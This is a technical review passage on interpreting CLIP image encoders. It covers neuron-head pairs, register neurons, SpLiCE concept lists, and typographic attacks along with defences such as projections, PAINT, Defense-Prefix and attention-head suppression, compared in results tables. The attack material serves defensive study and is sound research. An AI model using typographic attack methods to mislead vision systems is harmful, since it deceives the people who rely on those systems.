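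A single attention head can be hard to interpret because it combines contributions from all 3,072 neurons. TextSpan's top descriptions for head 21 are "slr", "vantage" and "jetta", which have no obvious connection. Neuron 624 has the descriptions "wings", "butterfly" and "kite". For the pair of neuron 624 and head 21, the strongest word is "butterfly", and the images to which the pair contributes most show butterflies on clothing.

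However, the pair's direction was much closer to "butterfly" than to "butterfly clothing", so Bu and Gandelsman noticed the narrower meaning only by looking at the images. They then examined six more neurons and found that each had several pairs with narrower meanings. They had drawn the six at random from thirty neurons that already matched an English word well, so the result may not hold for neurons in general.

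Some pairs also contribute far more than others. Keeping the most important 20% and averaging out the rest lowered accuracy by about 5%. Keeping the top 10% of pairs gave accuracy nearly 38% higher than keeping the top 10% of neurons. Both choices keep the same number of pairs, but keeping a neuron means keeping all 48 of its pairs, including the unimportant ones.

Many pairs still respond to several unrelated things. Bu and Gandelsman measured how similar each component's top ten images were to one another, and found closely matching images for far more pairs than neurons. But there are 48 times as many pairs as neurons, so this count doesn't show that a typical pair is more consistent than a typical neuron.

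They used the pairs for two tasks, one of which was to outline many kinds of object in the same photograph. For each class, they multiplied the neurons' activation maps by the heads' heatmaps, which helped when one of the two was wrong. In one picture, the neurons chosen for "dog" were active on a cat. The average overlap with hand-drawn outlines was 26.2%, compared with 22.8% for the best earlier method on the same ResNet and 40.1% for a method for vision transformers. The best result used the 20,000 pairs closest to each class name. With only 100, the overlap fell to 20.0%, so the information about a class isn't confined to a few well-labelled pairs.

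The other task was to track how a collection of images changes. In a dataset of car photographs, the researchers took the five pairs closest to "yellow" and measured the pairs' share of the embedding for each model year. The correlation between this share and the actual proportion of yellow cars was 0.85, and the same test for "convertible" gave 0.71. A similar measurement might show whether a generator's pictures are drifting towards a particular subject.

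### When a neuron changes where the model looks

The second-order formula includes only the effects a neuron has through one later attention head. It leaves out effects that pass through another MLP or a second head, as well as interactions between neurons. For example, Gandelsman and colleagues point out that a neuron that pushes towards "dog" might stay inactive when another pushes towards "frog". The formula also treats the attention weights as fixed, although a neuron can change them by altering the tokens that later heads compare.

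A few neurons affect the output mainly through later attention layers. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, studied a ViT-B/16 from the OpenCLIP project. Fewer than ten neurons in its layer 6 are consistently very active on a few patches, mostly plain background. These neurons make the patches' vectors unusually long, and the class token then attends strongly to those patches. Jiang and colleagues call them register neurons and found others like them in earlier layers.

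Setting the register neurons' activations to zero lowered ImageNet accuracy by about 20%, even though these neurons don't represent any subject. When the researchers moved the activations to an extra blank token instead, accuracy stayed at 71.3%. The model needs a long vector somewhere, but not in any particular patch. A list of words for such a neuron would therefore miss what it does. Bu and Gandelsman found something similar in the ResNet, where the pooling layer always attends strongly to the last position and fewer than 18 neurons control how strongly.

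A patch with one of these long vectors loses the information about its own part of the image, so moving a long vector onto a patch can hide that part from CLIP. Jiang and colleagues used text-recognition software to find the largest piece of writing in each of about 1,000 typographic attack images, then moved the long vectors onto those patches. The attacks' success rate fell from 50.5% to 7.5%. Covering the writing with a flat colour gave almost the same rate (7.6%). Moving the vectors changed the activations of only about 0.02% of the model's neurons.

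## Which attention heads read written words, and what happens when they are suppressed?

Jiang and colleagues stopped most typographic attacks by disrupting the patches that contain the writing, but they needed text-recognition software to find those patches. If only certain attention heads carry written words to the class token, suppressing those heads should work on any image without locating the writing. How well this works also shows how separate CLIP's reading is from its object recognition. Researchers first looked for that separation in the final embedding, without asking which heads were responsible.

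### Removing spelling from the embedding

In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) compared photographs with pictures of written class names, using only the image encoder. The closest picture showed the right name for 10.6% of ImageNet photographs and 15.6% of photographs of places, whereas guessing would be right less than 1% of the time. So the encoder places a picture of the word "playground" somewhat closer to photographs of playgrounds than to photographs of other scenes.

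CLIP was also tested on pictures of nonsense strings, each three to eight random letters long. It matched each picture to the right string out of 20,000 about 62% of the time, compared with 76% for real words. Most of these strings almost certainly never appeared in its training data, so CLIP must be able to put a spelling together from letters without having learned a meaning for it.

Materzyńska and colleagues trained a matrix W to separate the two abilities by projecting image and text embeddings into a smaller space. Each training example has five parts: a photograph, its class name, a string of letters, a picture of that string, and the photograph with the string written on it. The "forget to spell" version moves the photograph with writing towards the plain photograph and its class name, and away from the string. The "learn to spell" version does the opposite. Both versions add the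 penalty ‖I − WWᵀ‖, which keeps W close to orthogonal, so it selects directions from the embedding without stretching them.

| What CLIP has to identify | Original | "Forget to spell" | "Learn to spell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object in an ordinary photograph | 56.7% | 50.4% | 0.2% |
| Object in a photograph with writing | 33.0% | 40.6% | 0.1% |
| Real word written on a photograph | 62.6% | 0.2% | 90.3% |

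The two abilities therefore use largely different directions in the embedding. Spelling needs few of them, since the "learn to spell" version worked best with 64 of the 512 dimensions.

But removing spelling information from the embedding lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by six points, and accuracy was still ten points lower on photographs with writing than on those without. Some of that remaining gap may come from letters covering the object. The word may also have shifted the embedding along directions that CLIP uses for objects, in which case removing the spelling information would not undo that shift.

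### Changing the weights or the labels

*Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (2022) introduced a method called PAINT, which changes the whole image encoder. It fine-tunes a copy of the encoder on images with misleading text, then mixes the copy's weights with the original ones:

$$\theta_{\text{patched}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

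A small α keeps most of the original model's abilities, and a larger one gives more protection. Training on computer-generated attacks raised ViT-L/14's accuracy on photographs of real attacks by 41 percentage points, even though the training set didn't include the classes in those photographs.

Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, left both encoders unchanged and learned a single new "word". It goes before the class name, so the label becomes "a photo of a", then the new word, then "dog". The word has no spelling, only a vector that the text encoder reads like any other word's vector. Training minimises

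$$L = L_{\text{defence}} + 3\,L_{\text{identity}}$$

The first term penalises wrong answers on attacked images. The second penalises any change in the class probabilities on clean images, so that adding the prefix to "dog" doesn't change the word's meaning.

Azuma and Matsui compared the three defences using ViT-B/32. The first column below is an average over ten ordinary datasets, the second uses the same datasets with text added by software, and the third uses three collections of photographed attacks.

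| Method | No added text | Text added by software | Photographed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.6% | 34.6% | 46.8% |
| Materzyńska and colleagues' projection | 49.5% | 37.4% | 63.6% |
| PAINT | 59.6% | 49.9% | 55.0% |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.9% | 44.2% | 64.5% |

PAINT did best on the kind of attack it was trained on and worst on real photographs. The projection lost twelve points on ordinary images, twice as much as in the original experiment, which suggests that it works better on ImageNet's subjects than on others.

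The Defense-Prefix result is the most informative about CLIP. The method leaves the image embeddings unchanged, including what they encode about the writing, yet accuracy on photographed attacks rose by almost 18 points. So the embedding of an attacked image often still contains enough information to identify the object, but an ordinary class name doesn't pick it out. Because the embeddings don't change, the method is also convenient for anyone who has already stored millions of them. However, it needs a class name to put the prefix in front of, and a prompt such as "a quiet street after rain" has no obvious one.

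### Where the written word reaches the class token

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues looked for the parts of the encoder that read written words, which none of these methods do. They studied five vision transformers from the OpenCLIP project, ranging in size from ViT-B to ViT-bigG.

Researchers wrote the name of a wrong class at a random place on each image in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. At every layer, they trained two linear probes on the class token, one to name the object and the other to name the written word.

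The object probe improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probe did badly through the first half of the network, then improved abruptly in the second half. By the last layer, it could identify which of the 100 words was on the image from the class token with over 99% accuracy in every model.

Probe accuracy tended to rise after attention layers and fall after MLPs, so Hufe and colleagues searched only among attention heads.

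### Choosing which heads to switch off

To find candidates, they took 10,000 photographs with little or no writing and added text at the bottom of each. They then measured how much of each head's attention went to the patches with text. For head i in layer ℓ, the Typographic Attention Score is

$$T_{i,\ell}=\sum_{x\in\mathcal D}\frac{\sum_{t}\mathbb 1(t)\,A^{*}_{i,\ell,t}(x)}{\sum_{t}A^{*}_{i,\ell,t}(x)}$$

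A* is the attention weight from the class token to patch t, and the indicator 𝟙(t) is 1 if the patch contains text and 0 otherwise. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.6 to the class token, 0.3 to the patches with text and 0.1 to all the others. The weight on the class token doesn't count, so this image adds 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75 to the head's score.

In ViT-B, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all of them in the second half of the network. The word probe began to improve quickly only after the layers with these heads.

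A high score alone is ambiguous, because a head that always attends to the bottom of the picture would get one too. The second step therefore tests heads on attacked images with the text in random places. Starting with the highest-scoring head, the software tries switching off each one in addition to those already chosen. A head joins the set only if this improves accuracy on the attacked images and keeps accuracy on clean images within one percentage point of the original model's. The search ends when a head would break that limit or after ten heads in a row bring no improvement.

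"Switching off" means setting what the head adds to the class token to zero. The head can still pass information between patches.

| Model | Heads switched off | Clean images | Images with added text | Same, text blurred instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 74.4 → 75.0% | 46.9 → 66.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-L | 29 | 79.8 → 79.5% | 51.9 → 72.2% | 75.1% |
| ViT-H | 24 | 83.7 → 83.4% | 54.1 → 75.3% | 80.0% |
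| ViT-g | 29 | 83.2 → 82.6% | 46.7 → 68.8% | 79.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 85.1 → 84.7% | 61.9 → 78.6% | 80.8% |

The largest gain is 22.06 percentage points, for ViT-g, and no model lost as much as one point on clean images. By the paper's count, the heads make up 4.5% to 10.1% of each model's total. That count seems wrong for the larger models, because it gives ViT-L 288 heads, or 12 per layer, while ViT-L/14 has 16. Either the highest share is about 7.6% rather than 10.1%, or the search left out a quarter of the heads.

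Switching off the heads recovers 60 to 73% of the accuracy lost to the added text. The last column shows a much simpler defence, in which text-recognition software finds the writing and blurs it before the image reaches CLIP. Blurring worked better in all five models and hardly affected results on clean images. Hufe and colleagues report this and point out that blurring takes extra computation for every image, whereas the heads only have to be found once. The test also favours blurring, because the added text is in three common fonts that the software can easily find.

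Results on real photographs were mixed. With ViT-L, switching off heads scored 71.0% on RTA-100, Azuma and Matsui's collection of 1,000 photographed attacks, compared with 62.2% for Defense-Prefix. On Materzyńska and colleagues' smaller collection, switching off heads scored 60.6%, compared with 82.8% for Defense-Prefix.

The same procedure helped a version of CLIP trained to diagnose skin lesions. Misleading text lowered its accuracy on one melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off heads raised it to 81.4%. On another dataset, the text lowered accuracy from 35.7% to 19.5%, and switching off heads raised it to only 24.4%.

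### A dial instead of a switch

Hufe and colleagues examined the highest-scoring head in ViT-B more closely. It attends more to the patches when images have added text. On ordinary ImageNet images it mostly attends to the class token, but there is a second group of images on which it attends more to the patches. The researchers found watermarks and copyright notices in that group.

This attention detects text fairly well. Given one image with added text and one without, the head attends more to the patches of the image with text about 89% of the time. When an image has no text, the head seems to attend to the class token by default.

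In a finer test than deletion, the researchers set the attention on the class token to a value α between 0 and 1 in all the chosen heads, and scaled the attention on the patches to add up to 1 − α. Raising α weakened the influence of the written word and made the model more likely to name the object. Lowering it made the attack more effective than in the original model. This two-way effect is stronger evidence of the heads' role than a deletion, because damage to the model could explain a change after deletion but is unlikely to make an attack more effective.

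### Measuring what a head passes on

Attention weights show where a head gets its information, but not what that information is. A head could attend to a sticky note and pass on only that it is yellow. To address this, Liu and colleagues' 2026 paper on training-free localisation combines attention weights with the content each head passes on.

They choose a direction u in the head's output space and calculate how strongly each patch's vector points that way. If patch j has attention weight A_j and strength V_j, the head's output along u is F, the sum of all the products A_jV_j. The effect of slightly raising the attention score of patch j is then

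$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j}=A_j\,(V_j-F)$$

For example, suppose F is 1.5 and a patch has attention 0.4. If its strength is 3, its attribution is 0.4 × (3 − 1.5) = 0.6. If its strength is 1.5, its attribution is zero, because attending to it more would change nothing. The Text Attribution Score is the average positive attribution of the patches with text, divided by the sum of that average and the same average for the other patches. A score of 0.5 means that text and non-text patches matter equally.

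The directions are random, and there are sixteen for every dimension of the space. Liu and colleagues call this a "stochastic lottery", on the theory that some random directions will lie close to a real concept by chance. But a head's score is the average over all its directions, so it may not depend on the ones that do. A patch's positive attribution, averaged over many random directions, is proportional to its attention weight times the distance between its vector and the head's output. So the score is probably higher for heads that attend to text and also get something distinctive from it, whatever the directions mean.

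The method searches only the last fifth of the layers and selects heads that score at least one standard deviation above their layer's average. It needs 1,280 images without class labels and takes less than a minute on one graphics processor. In the selected heads, it then moves all of the class token's attention onto the class token itself (α = 1).

### Finding the heads with a sparse dictionary

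In the paper on label-free localisation, Liu and colleagues replace the random directions with learned ones. They train a small network, closely related to a sparse autoencoder, that predicts an attention layer's output from a few active features out of a large set. Its encoder has a separate part for each head, so every feature belongs to exactly one head. They train it on ImageNet photographs without labels.

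The learned features make a second measure possible, the Clarity Score. For a feature c, it takes the N images that activate the feature most and averages the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings over all pairs:

$$\mathrm{CS}(c)=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos\big(M_{\text{image}}(I_i),\,M_{\text{image}}(I_j)\big)$$

A feature for Siamese cats has a high score because its images look alike. A feature for similar words, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor", has a low score because its images may have nothing in common except the writing. Heads whose features have low average scores are therefore likely to respond to written words. Selecting heads this way requires no labels, added text or attacked images.

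Liu and colleagues also tried suppressing a selected head only when it responds unusually strongly. They measured the average size of the head's contribution to the class token on images without text. For a new image, they suppressed the head only if its contribution was more than a chosen number of standard deviations above that average.

The table gives averages over the same five OpenCLIP models. "Edited images" are ImageNet-100 pictures to which an image editor has added words in forms such as neon signs, billboards and engraved plates.

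| Method | Clean images | RTA-100 | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| Random directions | 81.0% | 71.7% | 77.0% |
| Dictionary, Text Attribution Score | 81.1% | 70.8% | 76.7% |
| Dictionary, Clarity Score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 75.3% |
| Clarity Score, only when unusually active | 81.4% | 67.7% | 74.8% |

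The largest improvement Liu and colleagues report across five models and four collections of attacks is 46.9 points. It comes from ViT-H/14 on Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs, where selection by Clarity Score raised accuracy from 39.4% to 86.2%. That collection has fewer than 200 photographs, and the confidence interval for the gain runs from 39 to 54 points. The smallest gain, 6.4 points for ViT-L/14 on PAINT's 110 photographs, could be due to chance. Gains on the larger collections are typically about 15 to 18 points.

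Random directions did at least as well as the dictionary in this table. In a separate comparison, Liu and colleagues ranked heads by attribution without a dictionary, and this ranking predicted the effect of suppressing each head better than the dictionary's Text Attribution Scores did. So finding these heads doesn't require learned features. The reasons to use the dictionary are that the Clarity Score can work without any text in the images and that people can inspect what the features respond to.

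Suppressing heads only when they are unusually active helps most where permanent suppression does the most damage. ViT-bigG/14 lost 3.3 points on clean images when the heads chosen by Clarity Score were always suppressed, but only 0.4 when they were suppressed selectively.

### When the same few words keep appearing

The Clarity Score fails if the images used to calculate it contain only a few different words. Liu and colleagues added text to 2,500 images and checked how well the resulting ranking of heads predicted the benefit of suppressing each one. In ViT-B/16, the rank correlation was 0.61 without added text and 0.17 when all the text came from a set of five words. In ViT-H/14, it dropped from 0.28 to zero.

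The Clarity Score relies on the same embeddings it is supposed to diagnose. If a feature's top images all contain the word "sale", CLIP puts them close together because of that word, so the feature looks as coherent as one for Siamese cats. Using a hundred different words reduced this problem but didn't remove it.

Measuring similarity with DINOv2, an image model trained without captions, fixed the problem. With the same five words and the same top images, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.28. The features were already informative, but CLIP was unsuitable for judging whether their images looked alike.

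### Is it a reading circuit?

Hufe and colleagues call the chosen heads a "typographic circuit". The strongest version of that claim is that CLIP has a small set of heads that specialize in reading text, and that removing them leaves a model that can't read but can still recognize other things in an image.

The best support comes from comparing the chosen heads with random ones. For each of the five models, Liu and colleagues drew twenty random sets of late heads, each as large as the set chosen by Clarity Score. On average, suppressing a random set changed accuracy on images with added text by −5 to +8 points, depending on the model. Suppressing the chosen heads raised accuracy by 13 to 23 points, more than the best of the twenty random sets in every model, although the margin in ViT-bigG/14 was only 0.2 points.

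The difference between chosen and random heads is even clearer on clean images. Suppressing random sets of heads lowered accuracy by 4 to 12 points on average, and one set lowered it by 62. Suppressing the chosen sets lowered it by at most 3.3 points, even though the Clarity Score selection had no way to avoid heads that matter for ordinary recognition. The chosen heads therefore seem less important for recognising objects than other late heads.

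Reading also seems fairly concentrated in a few heads. In ViT-H/14, Liu and colleagues raised accuracy on RTA-100 from 53.4% to 66.5% by suppressing four heads. Accuracy reached 76.3% with 15 heads suppressed and was about the same with 24.

"Reading" may be too strong a word for what these heads do. Liu and colleagues repeated their scoring with scrambled letter shapes in place of words, and the ranking of the heads hardly changed in ViT-B/16 (a rank correlation of 0.98) and changed only moderately in ViT-H/14 (0.79). A head that depended on recognising words should have scored much lower on shapes that spell nothing. The heads seem to respond to anything that looks like writing and pass it on. The MLPs and earlier layers could be largely responsible for telling "taxi" from "trash".

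When a plain or blank strip replaced the text at the edge of the image, the head ranking for the smaller model, ViT-B/16, predicted the benefit of suppression almost as well as before. Some of its "lexical" heads may therefore attend to borders in general rather than to writing specifically. In ViT-H/14, the ranking became nearly useless with such strips, so its heads are more specific to text.

The circuit is also incomplete. After suppression, ViT-H/14 still classified about 14% of the photographs in RTA-100 by the written word instead of the object, down from 42%. Some of the word's influence must come through other heads, or through patches that already carried information about the word before the late layers.

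In real models, the attack works through a few dozen heads, not a single letter head as in the made-up example of an apple with an "iPod" note. Suppressing these heads recovers most, but not all, of the lost accuracy. That partial separation is still useful, and it fits with Materzyńska and colleagues' finding that spelling and seeing use mostly different directions.

### How much else the heads do

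The small losses on clean images were measured mostly on ImageNet classes, and Dyslexify's search limited those losses to one point, so other tasks are a fairer test. In ViT-L, accuracy fell by 1.7 points on types of aircraft and by 1.2 points on types of food. Aircraft often have names and numbers painted on them, so the suppressed heads may have been helping the model read useful text, but a 1.7-point drop is too small to confirm this.

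These tests all measure whether the model can name the main subject, so they don't cover much of what people use a CLIP score for, such as judging how well an image matches a style, a mood or a long prompt. Some of the heads may also respond to borders or other high-contrast marks, so suppressing these heads could change scores for posters, comics and framed pictures in ways that ImageNet accuracy doesn't measure.

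The evidence that particular heads matter is weak in chat models that accept images. These models use the vectors of all the patches, so Liu and colleagues set the chosen heads' output to zero for every patch instead of only protecting the class token. On questions about images with misleading text, accuracy rose from 70.1% to 71.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 48.2% to 49.8% for Gemma 3 12B, but didn't change for InternVL3.5-14B.

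Liu and colleagues later compared the chosen heads in Gemma 3 12B with one random set of the same size. The random set did just as well on the easy and medium questions, and the chosen heads did better only on the hard ones, by 28 correct answers out of 3,166. Finding the heads that read words therefore doesn't explain most of the small gain in that model.

Outside users of a closed chat model can't switch off its attention heads. *QuISE* (2026) describes a defence that edits the image instead. It finds the text influencing the answer, makes two versions of the image with other words unrelated to the picture or the question, and changes the answer only if both versions produce the same new answer.

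### When the words belong in the picture

Suppressing the heads makes CLIP worse at reading, which matters when an image is meant to include text. Hufe and colleagues measured this by having CLIP choose the right word from a short list for each image in IIIT5K, a collection of cropped pictures of words. ViT-B's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0%, and ViT-bigG's from 74.8% to 54.5%. With longer lists, each of the five models lost about 9 to 20 points.

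A model altered like this would be poor at checking whether the text on a generated shop sign matches the prompt, and at filtering out images whose only objectionable content is a written slogan. Hufe and colleagues recommend their altered models only where misleading text is a bigger danger than failing to read text.

Suppressing heads only when they respond unusually strongly to writing doesn't solve this, because a legitimate shop sign can cause such a response just as easily as a misleading sticky note. Liu and colleagues didn't measure how much their methods reduce the model's ability to read.

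The encoder produces the same embedding whether the user cares about the object or the writing. One solution is to keep both kinds of information and choose between them when computing the score. Materzyńska and colleagues' two projections come close to this, because both start from the same embedding. A user could apply the "forget to spell" projection to check whether a picture contains a bakery, and the "learn to spell" projection to check whether the sign says "bakery". The first check would be somewhat less accurate than one using the original embedding, but a picture of the word alone would be much less likely to be mistaken for a picture of the shop.

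## Can a CLIP embedding be rewritten as a short list of named concepts?

The two projections by Materzyńska and colleagues separate written words from depicted things, but neither names what an image contains. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, try to name the contents by rewriting an image's embedding as a weighted sum of everyday words and phrases. For ImageNet's pictures of curly-coated retrievers, the main terms are "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog".

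SpLiCE needs no training and uses only the finished embedding, so it works for both ResNets and vision transformers. It can also describe previously stored embeddings. But it can't show which heads or neurons added a concept to the embedding.

### Choosing the words

Bhalla and colleagues took the most frequent words and two-word phrases from the captions in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million web images. They left out sexual and other unsafe captions, removed entries until no two had embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.9, and dropped phrases whose embedding was almost the average of their two words' embeddings. This left 10,000 single words and 5,000 phrases, such as "coffee", "silver" and "birthday party".

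SpLiCE uses the same vocabulary for every task. Earlier methods usually had a language model suggest concepts for a particular set of classes. When Bhalla and colleagues tried that kind of vocabulary in SpLiCE, it gave lower accuracy and a worse reconstruction. The source of the captions seems to matter less. On CIFAR-100, 10,000 words from COCO's captions worked about as well as 10,000 from LAION, while 5,000 words from either source gave lower accuracy.

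Leaving out unsafe captions may remove some of the words that people would look for when using the lists for content filtering.

### Fitting the weights

Because of the modality gap, a sum of word embeddings wouldn't match an image's embedding. So SpLiCE subtracts the average image embedding, computed on COCO, from each image embedding and the average vocabulary embedding from each word embedding, then rescales the results to length one. To check that subtracting the image average doesn't discard content, Bhalla and colleagues decomposed the average image embedding. They got "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post", which describe web photographs in general.

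SpLiCE then solves

$$w^{*}=\underset{w\ge 0}{\arg\min}\ \lVert Cw-z\rVert_2^2+2\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

Here z is the centred image embedding, C has one column for each word's centred embedding, and w holds one weight per word. The first term is the squared distance between z and the weighted sum of the word embeddings. The second term is the sum of the weights times 2λ, which penalises every word used and makes most weights exactly zero. A larger λ gives a shorter list. Penalising the number of words would be more direct, but finding the best list would then take far too long, so the sum of the weights is the usual substitute.

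The condition w ≥ 0 means that words can only be added. A negative weight would be hard to interpret, because a word like "tiger" has no opposite. Even when a word has an opposite, CLIP doesn't put the two in opposite directions. Across 71 pairs of antonyms, the average cosine similarity after centring was 0.14, while vectors in opposite directions have a similarity of −1. The similarity between a word and the same word with "not" in front was 0.61. When Bhalla and colleagues allowed negative weights, the reconstruction improved slightly, but the listed words matched people's captions less well.

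The approach assumes that CLIP combines a picture's contents roughly by adding them. Bhalla and colleagues tested this by placing two ImageNet pictures in opposite corners of a blank image. The weighted sum of the two separate embeddings that best matched the combined image's embedding used weights of 0.48 and 0.45 on average, so both pictures counted about equally. But the cosine similarity between that sum and the combined image's embedding was only 0.76, so adding is a rough approximation.

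### How much a short list loses

Bhalla and colleagues recommend about 10 to 30 concepts per image, partly because earlier research found that people best understand explanations with fewer than 32 concepts. The table shows the zero-shot accuracy of an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 when they replaced each embedding with one rebuilt from 20 to 35 concepts.

| Dataset | Original embedding | Rebuilt from the list |
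|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 90% | 86% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 67% | 66% |
| STL-10 (ten broad classes) | 96% | 96% |
| VOC 2007 (everyday objects) | 92% | 83% |

With 512 concepts, as many as the embedding has dimensions, ImageNet accuracy was the same as the original model's, but 512 concepts are too many to count as a short list.

A later measurement is much less favourable. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) found that SpLiCE lowered ImageNet accuracy from 61.9% to 42.9%. The rebuilt embeddings gave the same answer as the originals for only about half the images. In caption searches for COCO photographs, the top result was correct 32.3% of the time, compared with 51.9% for the original embeddings.

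They were presenting a rival method, GRACE, so they had less reason to get the best results from SpLiCE. But ImageNet is hard for any method that describes images with a list of short phrases. Many of its classes are species, such as the red-breasted merganser, and Bhalla and colleagues raised accuracy considerably by adding the class names to the vocabulary. GRACE, which also uses a fixed vocabulary but trains a network to choose the weights, reached only 48.0%. So the way SpLiCE fits its weights explains only part of the loss.

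The reconstruction is worse than the accuracy suggests. The rebuilt embeddings were often no closer to the originals than embeddings rebuilt from 15,000 random directions. Bhalla and colleagues think this is because CLIP also encodes things that aren't concepts, such as camera orientation and lighting. Yet their concept lists include "macro shot" and "blackandwhite bw", which they present as evidence that CLIP encodes perspective and lighting.

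The lists probably leave out some content because the vocabulary has no name for it. For example, Materzyńska and colleagues showed that CLIP can match a picture of random letters to the right string, and no common word or phrase describes such a string.

A poor reconstruction matters when the exact score is used. Classification can tolerate one because the right class only has to score highest. But the results of a filter with a fixed threshold, or an average CLIPScore, can change a lot even if the order of the classes stays the same.

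### Uses for the lists

SpLiCE is most convincing as a way to find patterns in a large collection of pictures, because people can check the patterns against the pictures. Bhalla and colleagues averaged the concept lists for the "woman" and "man" classes in CIFAR-100. "Swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts for "woman", while the only clothing terms in the top fifty for "man" were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". They then checked the photographs and found that at least 70 of the 600 pictures of women showed them in bikinis, in underwear or partly undressed. "Lilac flowers" also stood out for ImageNet's monarch butterflies, and nearly half of the validation pictures in that class contained purple flowers.

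The lists can also show how a collection of images changes over time. In photographs of cars from 1991 to 2012, the weights of "yellow" and "convertible" rose and fell with the proportions of yellow cars and convertibles. Bu and Gandelsman found something similar with neuron-head pairs. The weights have no natural unit, so they show a trend but not what percentage of the cars are yellow.

Editing a classifier means setting some concepts' weights to zero before using the list. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, removing "glasses" and "eyewear" lowered zero-shot accuracy at detecting glasses from 88% to 69%. Accuracy at classifying gender fell only from 97% to 96%.

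Bhalla and colleagues also trained a classifier on Waterbirds and removed "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and every phrase containing "forest". Accuracy rose from 48% to 60% for waterbirds on land and fell by one point for landbirds on land. These edits change only the list and whatever uses it, so a filter or generator that uses the original CLIP embedding doesn't benefit.

### How a dog can vanish from the list

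The penalty can cause the list to omit something that is in the picture. Suppose a two-dimensional vocabulary has three entries: "dog" at (1, 0), "grass" at (0, 1) and "park" at (0.6, 0.8), and a photograph of a dog on grass has the embedding (0.6, 0.8).

Two lists reproduce this embedding exactly. One is "park" with a weight of 1. The other is "dog" with 0.6 and "grass" with 0.8. The weights add up to 1.0 for the first list and 1.4 for the second, so SpLiCE selects the first and leaves out "dog", although there is a dog in the picture.

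The penalty also shrinks the weights. With λ = 0.2, the best weight for "park" is 0.8, which leaves (0.12, 0.16) of the image embedding unexplained. A word joins the list only if its dot product with the unexplained part is greater than λ. For "dog" this is 0.12, so its weight stays at zero. With 512 dimensions, a dog in the image would often change the embedding in a way that "park" doesn't cover, and "dog" would return to the list if that change were large enough.

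Something similar seems to happen with real images. Bhalla and colleagues found that nouns dominate SpLiCE's lists in every dataset they examined, and they suggest that one noun often replaces several words, as "lemon" can replace "yellow" and "fruit". So a generated picture may contain a lot of yellow even if "yellow" is missing from its list.

Pruning the vocabulary doesn't prevent this competition. "Park" and "grass" have a cosine similarity of 0.8 in the example, so pruning at 0.9 would keep both. Peirone and colleagues grouped the entries of a 15,000-concept LAION vocabulary by similarity and got 120 clusters with a median of about 110 entries. One cluster contains "kitchen", "kitchen design", "small kitchen" and "kitchen pantry". Any of these could take weight from the others, so adding up the weights of related entries is safer than relying on the weight of one.

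If the right word is missing from the vocabulary, SpLiCE uses related ones. It lists "poodle" for curly-coated retrievers because of their curls, and a reader who didn't know the class might think the pictures showed poodles. Adding the missing word helps, but it can change the lists for other images. In the example, adding "park" removes the dog from the list.

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) describes all the non-negative sums of a set of concepts as a cone. "Park" already lies inside the cone of "dog" and "grass", so adding it doesn't let SpLiCE describe any new image, but it does change which description SpLiCE chooses. The paper also points out that when concepts are learned from data, many different sets can reconstruct the same embeddings equally well, so the reconstruction error can't show which set is meaningful. SpLiCE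 avoids choosing between learned sets by fixing its vocabulary in advance, but its list of concepts then depends on that vocabulary and on λ as well as on CLIP.

### Whether CLIP uses the listed concepts

SpLiCE can also divide up a CLIP score. Let μ be the average image embedding, ρ the distance between the image's original embedding and μ, and e the part of z that the list leaves unexplained. For a text embedding t of length one, the score is

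$$s=\langle\mu,t\rangle+\rho\sum_j w_j\langle c_j,t\rangle+\rho\,\langle e,t\rangle$$

where c with index j is the centred embedding of word j. The sum in the middle gives each word's share of the score, and the last term is the share that no listed word accounts for.

These shares depend on which list is used, so they don't necessarily explain the score. The invented photograph's dot product with "dog" is 0.6. All of this comes from "park" with the first list (1 × 0.6 = 0.6) and from "dog" with the second (0.6 × 1 = 0.6). Both lists reproduce the score exactly, so the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either one.

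*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) calls an explanation faithful if it represents the model's internal computation. SpLiCE fits its weights after that computation has finished, so a good fit alone doesn't show that they are faithful. Switching off attention heads and measuring the effect is a more direct test because it changes the computation itself.

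The clearest warning about these concept lists comes from text embeddings, where there is no modality gap. Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *What Does Prompt Learning Change?*, applied SpLiCE to prompts before and after CoOp, a method that replaces the words "a photo of a" with vectors learned from labelled images. CoOp raised accuracy on satellite pictures by 60 percentage points. But for the class "Annual Crop Land", "farmland" and "crops" dropped out of the top ten concepts, and the words that moved in included "defend" and "baseman", which don't explain why the new prompt works better.

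The fit was still very good, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 between the original and rebuilt prompts. But each rebuilt prompt took about 450 words, so the top ten are only a small part of the list. Kamiya and colleagues say that some of the changes may come from similar words replacing each other in the fit rather than from CoOp.

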